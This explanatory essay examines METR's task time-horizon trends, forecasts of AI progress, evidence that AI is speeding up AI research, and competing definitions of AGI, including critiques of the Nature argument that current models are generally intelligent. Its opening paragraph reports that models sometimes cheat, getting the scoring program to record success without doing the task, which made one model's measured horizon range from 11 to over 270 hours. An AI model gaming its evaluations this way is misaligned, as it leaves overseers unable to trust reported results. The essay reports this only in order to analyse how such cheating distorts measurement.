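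Cheating also makes measurement harder, because a model can sometimes get the scoring program to record a success without doing the task. METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The gap is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months.

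The November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks.

Estimates of the doubling time also vary. METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. METR later estimated the doubling time for the faster period at about four months. In January 2026, METR (2026) changed some of the tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. According to Faisal, the latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

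Progress has clearly sped up since the early years, and a doubling time of about four months fits the recent models reasonably well. The 89-day figure depends too much on the choice of tasks to be very reliable.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Unrealistic tasks are a serious problem, but a biased sample distorts the trend less. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be and the doubling time would stay the same.

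Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50 per cent standard because it leaves out reliability. Requiring more reliability greatly lowers the measured level of capability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. Extending the same curve to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure that last figure, so it shouldn't be taken literally, but an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time can't rely on the 50 per cent figure.

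METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

### From two days to a working year

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a working year of 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings. Counting from May 2026, when METR published the result for Mythos Preview, the dates are:

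| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 4 years 1 month | June 2030 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 2 years 4 months | September 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 2 years 1 month | June 2028 |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 1 year 8 months | January 2028 |

Requiring 80 per cent success delays these dates by about two doublings, because Mythos Preview's horizon at that level was 4 hours. On the four-month trend, the date moves from September 2028 to May 2029. On an exponential curve, even a large change in the standard moves the date by a fairly short time.

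If the trend held until one of these dates, an AI agent would complete about half of the self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer a year. Such a system would transform the software industry. But a year-long task on METR's scale has clear instructions and is scored by a program, and few people spend a year on work like that. METR compares its human times to those of a freelancer or a new hire, not someone who already knows the project. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

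The extrapolation also assumes that a task's length will keep predicting its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why this pattern should hold for tasks longer than the present ones, which run up to about 30 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* gives ranges for its dates, but these reflect only variation among the models, not uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

### The same progress in different units

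Progress over the same period looks much less dramatic on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where a constant gain in points each year plots as a straight line. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, using statistics similar to METR's but without tying the score to human working time. Epoch AI finds that frontier models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

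The two measures don't conflict. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points go with one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. If a model's score rises by ΔE points, its horizon H therefore grows to

H × 2^(ΔE/5).

At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings, so the horizon grows sevenfold every year. Someone can make the same models' progress look explosive by plotting hours or steady by plotting points. Elo ratings in chess have the same property.

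The points aren't the "true" measure, because the zero of such an index is arbitrary. A score of 160 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 80, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Hours have a true zero, but they measure how long people take, and a task that takes a person ten times as long may not be ten times as hard for a machine.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data. They estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI systems and compared that with how long it took people. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was in that easier range.

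This doesn't undermine the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the time tasks take humans and plotted their estimate of each system's ability instead. Suitably scaled, their chart was almost identical to METR's. AI systems have improved steadily on these tasks by either measure, but whether we call the improvement exponential depends on the unit.

### Where the human level is

Suppose a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T months. It reaches some higher level H* after

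T × log₂(H*/H₀)

months. METR's data supply H₀ and T. They don't supply H*, the level that counts as human or superhuman, and without it the formula gives no date at all. Someone who says that growth this fast must have passed the human level by now has assumed a value for H* without stating it.

The threshold could be set at a working year, or at a 40-year career because people pursue some problems for that long. Choosing the career would add 5.3 doublings, or 21 months on the four-month trend. The measured horizon also depends on which people AI is compared with. Naam notes that a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR has in mind, so a 40-hour horizon might shrink to 4 hours when measured against specialists.

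A deeper problem with using this scale for claims about superhuman ability is that METR gets most of its task lengths by timing people who succeeded. A system that completed all of those tasks would show that it can do what skilled professionals can do given enough time. To show that it surpasses the best people, it would have to succeed where they fail or produce better work.

A claim about general ability also needs a threshold in every field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential trends there but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a field has a horizon a hundred times shorter than software's and the same four-month doubling time, it lags software by more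 than two years. AI would not have superhuman general capability until it had crossed the threshold in most of the lagging fields.

METR has no time horizon for some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks requiring judgment that METR included in its November update. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

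The investment firm Sequoia Capital concluded in January 2026 that AGI had arrived. Its favourite evidence was the growth in time horizons, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its essay *2026* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which it says requires knowledge, reasoning and iteration. Sequoia argues that language models already had the first two and that coding agents had just acquired the third. Its main example is an agent that searches conference talks and social media for a job candidate, runs into several dead ends, and settles on one person after 31 minutes. Assuming that time horizons keep doubling every seven months, the essay projects that agents will reliably complete tasks that take human experts a full day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

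But the argument that AGI is already here depends entirely on the definition of AGI, not on the trend. According to Sequoia Capital, agents at the time could probably work reliably for about 30 minutes. If AGI required a reliable day's work, the same curve would put it two years away. Tree of Woe's commentary *Well, That Happened Fast* discussed the announcement the following month and described AGI as a stepping stone to superintelligence, a further threshold that isn't marked on the curve.

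### How earlier forecasts fared

Extrapolation has done better here than many people's intuitions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes. If we extend that to Astra's release in September 2026, a seven-month doubling time predicts between 9 and 10 hours, a four-month doubling time about 33, and an 89-day doubling time about 94. METR's estimate for Astra is about 40 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but the slowest forecast was too low by a factor of about four and the fastest was too high by a factor of about two.

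Some people had expected longer horizons by August 2025. That month, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for an 8-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, but there were no very large jumps.

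*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, included an even steeper curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, gave GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon as 25 minutes. Another user replied that this looked like strong evidence against the curve, which reached 4 hours by the end of the year, and could not see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear in time. None did, and Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes. Mythos Preview then reached 4 hours in early 2026, a few months later than the curve predicted. The user was right to doubt the curve for 2025, but it would have been a bad mistake to conclude that a 4-hour horizon was years away.

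*AI 2027* still predicted faster progress than has occurred. According to Naam, its original chart projected that AI would by now complete tasks that take people months, but METR's latest figure is a week.

Forecasts about AI research itself have erred in the other direction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team did not expect substantial acceleration. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

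### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the past trend may underestimate future progress. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent speedup in Anthropic's progress is the best evidence so far that this is happening. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined results from unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

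However, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the number ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 in other reasonable versions of the analysis. METR gets a lower figure when it includes other developers' models, and says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Naam adds that part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the leaders, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

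Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further doubts raised by METR itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make progress in any later period look faster by comparison.

Outsiders can't resolve these doubts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much. METR also thinks Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of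 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and pointed to its own research on how poorly calibrated such answers are.

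OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Fitting METR's type of curve to the four percentages gives a doubling time of three to five months, similar to that on METR's own tests. But four data points are weak evidence, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

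However, an agent that completes slightly under half of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50 per cent horizon of around three hours at most, less than a tenth of the working week that METR gives Astra. The gap is wider at 80 per cent success, where Naam calculates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than the ECI trend implies. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. Horizons at lower success rates could still have grown rapidly, if agents now sometimes complete much longer tasks but still make mistakes on short ones.

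A METR experiment reported in July also points to these limits. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers compete. It estimates that each 1 per cent improvement takes people about $2,500 worth of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent on budgets of up to $10,000 per run. Once spending passed a threshold of at most about $3,300, people produced more improvement for the money. These models are older than Astra and started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so the result probably underestimates what AI can do now.

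Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has since classified GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The company's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind the model. One researcher who works on the first stage of training told OpenAI that he was better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure he would stay better for long.

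## What counts as general intelligence, and the argument that current systems have it

A trend can show that AI has passed the human level only if that level is defined. Researchers and companies have given incompatible definitions, so the same model can be an AGI under one and fall well short under another.

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) recounts the muddled history of the term "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, in an article about military technology, and almost nobody noticed. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to a group of researchers who needed a title for a book. By then people were applying "artificial intelligence" to chess programs and spam filters, and the group wanted a name for the field's original ambition, a machine with the full range of human intelligence. The new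 name made clear that the machine should have broad abilities, but not how good it had to be at each one.

### Six definitions

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence. Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed a scale of levels in 2023. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave a mathematical definition of intelligence in 2007, and François Chollet, who designed the first ARC-AGI benchmark, defined it in 2019 as a kind of efficiency. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks as the terms of a bet. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is the usual standard for the strongest claims.

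| Definition | Whose level | On which tasks | Verdict on the best current systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Better than "humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Google DeepMind | From unskilled adults up to better than everyone | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Above the bottom level; top level not shown |
| Legg and Hutter | No human level specified | Every environment a computer could simulate | None possible |
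| Chollet | People meeting a task for the first time | Tasks new to the learner | Disputed |
| Marcus and Brundage | From ordinary film-goers to Nobel laureates | Ten listed tasks | None of the ten, by Marcus's count in September |
| Bostrom | Far beyond the best people | Virtually all fields | Not met |

Business Standard points out that OpenAI's definition requires a system to be both capable across many kinds of work and "highly autonomous", meaning that it works without a person directing every step. But the charter doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform, or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. On a lenient reading, a system could qualify by doing slightly more than half of all paid work better than an average worker, even if it were useless at the rest. On a strict reading, physical work counts, and no language model is close to qualifying. Even for office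 work, the evidence is thin. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on one of multi-step workflows, but we can't tell from either score how well a person would have done.

Morris's team separated the breadth of a system's abilities from its level of performance. In their scheme, an "emerging" AGI is about as good as or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. "Skilled" means having the skill being tested, so a system that translates Finnish is compared with people who know Finnish.

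In 2023 the team rated ChatGPT as emerging. The best models have improved enormously since then, and one could easily argue they are now competent, but the team didn't provide a list of tasks to settle the matter. A model at the 99th percentile in mathematics and the 20th at judging which research ideas deserve attention would have no obvious place on the scale.

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π gets the score

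Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that gives out rewards totalling at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 20 bits counts for only 1/1,024 as much as one with a complexity of 10.

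Nobody can compute this score. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program that might reproduce the environment, but some of those programs may run for a very long time before they produce anything, and others will run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will never stop. Someone who finds a 500-bit program that works has shown that K(μ) is at most 500, but may never be able to rule out a shorter one. The score also adds up results from infinitely many environments.

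José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later designed a practical test along similar lines, using environments that a program generates. But even an exact score would not show where people are on the scale, and it would depend mostly on the simplest environments, which are nothing like an office or a laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, keeps the idea of achieving many goals in many environments but denies that anyone can reduce it to a single quantity without arbitrary choices.

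Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill because a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data. He instead measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. By this measure, AlphaZero's millions of practice games make it less intelligent than its skill suggests. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning, and Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, at least with the harness that preserved its reasoning. But the move count covers only the experience Astra gained during the test. If we also count its training, Astra may well have learned far less efficiently than the testers did.

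The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, and writing legal briefs without inventing any cases. The two agreed that a system that could do eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. But three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. To reach eight, a system must do at least one of those three, which almost no human has done, so most people would fail this test of general intelligence.

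In remarks from September that appear in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in the bet. At least one now looks within reach. The tenth task is to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. OpenAI says it used Astra to do this for its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The bet is about arbitrary proofs, so one proof doesn't settle it, but the remaining gap seems to be in reliability.

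An early version of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Musk's announcement in November followed a mathematical proof. The proof may be relevant to scientific creativity, but it is no evidence about general wisdom or social skills.

### Astra and the proposed tests

Neither Huang nor Brockman defined AGI when they announced it in September. The AGI Society, a group of researchers in the field, therefore compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Some of these tests are very unlike a written exam. In Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. In computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, a system has to do the jobs people do for a living.

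The society found plenty of evidence on reasoning, programming, computer use and science, but nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. The evidence on Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain, came from earlier GPT models. Astra may still have the untested abilities, but they can't count in favour of the claim.

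The comparison also exposed an easy mistake, which is to credit one system with the abilities of several. OpenAI had announced the Navier–Stokes result within days of the claims about AGI, but the company said that a stronger internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had only formalised and verified it. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. The claim that a generally intelligent system exists requires one system with the whole range. Adding up the best result from each laboratory in each field would make AI as a whole look far more general than any single model is.

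The society concludes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test, because of the word "general".

### Who is moving the standard?

People who believe that AGI has arrived often complain that sceptics change the standard whenever a system meets it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, makes this charge against Marcus. He was one of many co-authors of *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which bases its definition on the theory of human intelligence tests. When Huang announced that AGI had been achieved, Marcus used the ten tasks as his standard instead.

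Marcus agreed on those tasks in 2024, a year before the definition with Hendrycks came out, so he didn't invent them to exclude Astra. But Forrester is right that several of them describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

The Turing test is a better example of a standard that people abandoned once machines could meet it, but they had a good reason to abandon it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, recall that some people said the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the test in 2014. The chatbot exploited superficial cues and the gullibility of non-experts. A test that a feeble program can pass doesn't measure what people hoped it would, and sometimes they find this out only when such a program passes. Chollet's method of replacing a benchmark once systems master it is also defensible, provided that ordinary people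 find the new one easy, because a system that fails at something nearly everyone can do still lacks an ability that people have.

The opposite complaint is that people who say AGI has arrived choose an easy standard. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that companies and some researchers have since weakened it to mean useful work or high benchmark scores. This history is a little oversimplified, because Gubrud's 1997 definition of the term already included usefulness in industrial and military operations. But they are right that a company selling AI benefits from a standard that its product meets.

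If OpenAI announced now that it had reached AGI, the announcement would be weaker evidence of what the company believes than it once would have been. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to include a clause that depended on reaching AGI, so an announcement would have had legal and financial consequences. A fixed term has since replaced that clause, and Huxiu reports that Brockman told journalists AGI no longer had any connection to the agreement.

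Huxiu also argues that the disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, since a real arrival would end the argument. This doesn't follow, because two people could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI if one requires an AGI to beat most workers and the other requires it to learn as efficiently as a child.

Both complaints are partly justified, but the one against people who claim AGI exists is more serious. Anyone who announces that AI has reached a threshold should define it, and Huang didn't. The most careful argument that AGI exists came from four academics who did state their standard.

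### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. They begin with a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their argument has three premises:

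1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. We infer this from their behaviour.
3. The same inference, applied fairly to current language models, succeeds.

So current language models have general intelligence.

Some researchers reject the first premise. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether humans are truly general. Hassabis replied to LeCun, a co-author, by distinguishing general intelligence from universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. A universal intelligence could do anything. Humans can't, but they can learn a remarkable variety of things, which is what most people mean by "general".

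Chen avoids the problem more simply. He told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". This comparison would hold even if nobody were generally intelligent. It is also a comparison with individuals, and no one is both a leading number theorist and a leading surgeon, so the four authors don't expect a machine to be both. They also deny that general intelligence has to be free of errors or work the way a human brain does.

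The argument for the second premise relies on everyday practice. We judge whether people understand by talking to them and seeing what problems they can solve, not by looking inside their heads, and no single test is decisive. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how a system works and behaves, whatever it is made of. But the premise is only about evidence, so accepting it doesn't require accepting functionalism, just as a doctor can infer an infection from a fever without believing that an infection is just a fever.

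To support the third premise, they arrange the evidence in three tiers:

- The Turing-test level is basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level includes gold-medal results at international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level is revolutionary scientific discovery.

They claim that the best models have reached the first two. They explicitly don't claim the third, and they complain that debates often confuse AGI with superintelligence. They see no reason to require a revolutionary discovery of a machine, since few people make one.

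Their article came out in February 2026, nine months before Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That proof is stronger evidence for the third tier than any available in February, though it covers only one field.

Many AI researchers would have rejected the conclusion that current systems have general intelligence. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and results have improved a great deal, so the survey is dated. It also measured expectations about a method rather than current systems' abilities, and respondents could have had different definitions of AGI in mind.

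### What happened in the Turing test

The best-known evidence for the lowest tier comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (a different Bergen), also of the University of California San Diego. They recruited 284 people, some of them students and the rest online volunteers. Each interrogator held two text conversations side by side for five minutes, one with another participant and one with a machine, and then decided which was the human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time.

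Johnson says that interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human much more often than they did actual humans. This follows from the test's design, in which interrogators had to choose between a machine and a person. They chose GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time, so they chose the person only 27 per cent of the time. If they could not tell the two apart at all, each figure would be 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 did better than that because it fitted their idea of a human chat partner more closely than the humans did.

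Jones and Bergen had told the model to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without these instructions it won only 36 per cent of the time. The study also included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that turns a user's statements into questions. ELIZA won 23 per cent of its conversations, while GPT-4o, a far more capable model that had no persona, won 21 per cent.

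The test puts ELIZA level with GPT-4o, so it is not a good measure of general ability. But the result does show that GPT-4.5 could hold a casual conversation well enough to pass for a person, which is roughly what the authors' lowest tier requires. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people deny that language models have passed the test, while others accept that they have but still deny that they are intelligent. Most of the authors' critics are in the second group, and a score of 100 per cent would not change their minds.

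### Look-up tables and false fruit

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues against the definition in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, using an old thought experiment. In it, a machine has an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. By looking up its replies, the machine could do any task that a person can do through a keyboard. But Maudlin says nobody would call the machine intelligent, only the people who programmed it.

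No one could build the table, because an alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10^1,477 different texts of 1,000 characters, while the visible universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that this doesn't matter, because he is showing that a system could behave intelligently without being intelligent.

Maudlin is right about that, so the ability to do human tasks can't be the whole meaning of "intelligent". But the argument requires only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, and the table's impossibility matters a great deal to that claim. When a model answers a question that no one has written down before, it can't have looked up the answer, so something else inside it must have produced the answer. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system doesn't need to be larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent,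 which is what he had to show.

His other argument is better. In a grocery store, you can recognise an apple at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if you learned that many people had been working hard to make fake fruit. Similarly, we can infer a great deal about other people from a little behaviour because we already know a lot about them, including that they have human brains and grew up among other humans. If a woman wins an olympiad medal, we can safely assume that she can also plan a trip or notice when a friend is upset. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, so we can infer much less from a medal about what else it can do.

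The inference still has some value, but evidence about a machine has to cover many more tasks directly, because we can't fill the gaps with what we know about people.

Looking inside the models would help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence: how a model behaves, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether the model uses that information. Researchers establish the last by altering that activity and observing what changes. Such evidence is scarce, and the clearest examples come from narrow settings, such as models that represent the positions on a game board. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, adds the example of "induction heads", small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and predict that whatever followed it before will follow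 again. They work on patterns that the model never saw in training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only blends memorised examples.

On the other side, Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but by different criteria. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts anyway. Anyone who looked only at the final classifications would have overestimated how similarly people and models judged. But the experimenters found this difference by testing behaviour more thoroughly, so the experiment supports the second premise as much as it weakens the third.

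In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and language models altogether. He argues that nobody fully knows how the human mind works, while engineers do know that a language model works by statistically predicting text. He says this principle already explains the model's behaviour, so we don't need intelligence to explain it.

But "it predicts text" describes what developers trained the model to do and explains very little about how the trained model does it. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Also, if explaining behaviour by a known mechanism ruled out intelligence, we would have to conclude that people have none once neuroscience fully explained their behaviour. Vannacci can answer that people are intelligent by definition, since we got the concept from them, but then having a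 known mechanism can't be what disqualifies a machine.

### Which tasks count as cognitive

Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, objects that the paper changes its definition of general intelligence halfway through. It first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, but when critics raise this, the paper calls the requirement anthropocentric. Story finds this puzzling, because the paper's own definition is based on what humans can do.

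The reply to the objection that general intelligence requires a body relies on cases such as Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Such cases show that people can lose the use of their muscles without becoming less intelligent, but they don't show that using a body involves no cognition. Will Conner, another commenter, points out that Hawking was still an embodied human being. He adds that the usual reason for requiring a body is that general intelligence involves adapting to feedback from one's surroundings, which has little to do with having human limbs.

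The best repair is to exclude physical tasks from the start, as Morris's team did. This makes the definition consistent but narrows the conclusion. Driving, for example, is mostly perception, prediction and judgment, so someone who excludes it can't claim that AI matches people at almost everything they do with their minds. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, makes the related complaint that the authors it criticizes switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI". They distinguish AGI from superintelligence, but many readers don't, and to those readers the term suggests the robots of science fiction.

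Some tasks that people do entirely with words still depend on knowledge that no one writes down. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because judges' published opinions discuss facts and legal doctrine but sometimes leave out the views on policy or politics that influenced the decision. A model trained on those opinions can't learn the omitted reasons from them.

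One commenter replied that this would make the model ignorant, not unintelligent. That is a fair defence, since a brilliant newcomer to the law would make the same mistake. But it doesn't support a claim of superhuman general capability, because a system that lacks what experienced judges know will predict and decide cases worse than they do, whatever we call the deficiency.

### Agency and learning

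Conner also objects that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them adaptively. The authors concede that current language models don't act unprompted, and that even coding agents usually start only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they describe as giving accurate answers only when asked. They say such an oracle would be intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require autonomy.

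A commenter at Leiter Reports argues that this misses part of what "general" involves, which is working out what is worth doing when nobody has specified the task. On this view, a system that relies on a user to decide that has only a set of abilities, and the general intelligence belongs to the user who chooses among them.

Defining intelligence to require choosing one's own problems is too strict. A research assistant who never suggests a project but does brilliantly at every one she gets is obviously intelligent. The objection has more force as a claim about ability, because choosing problems is itself a cognitive task, and among the most important in fields such as research. We can measure how well AI systems do it, as with any other task, and nothing in the technology seems to prevent them from improving. Another commenter notes that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and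 return to them after a dead end, and that researchers have built experimental agents that generate their own goals. Companies may prefer products that don't generate their own goals.

OpenAI's definition requires autonomy, since it refers to "highly autonomous systems". The oracle could therefore count as an AGI under the definition Chen and his co-authors use but not under OpenAI's.

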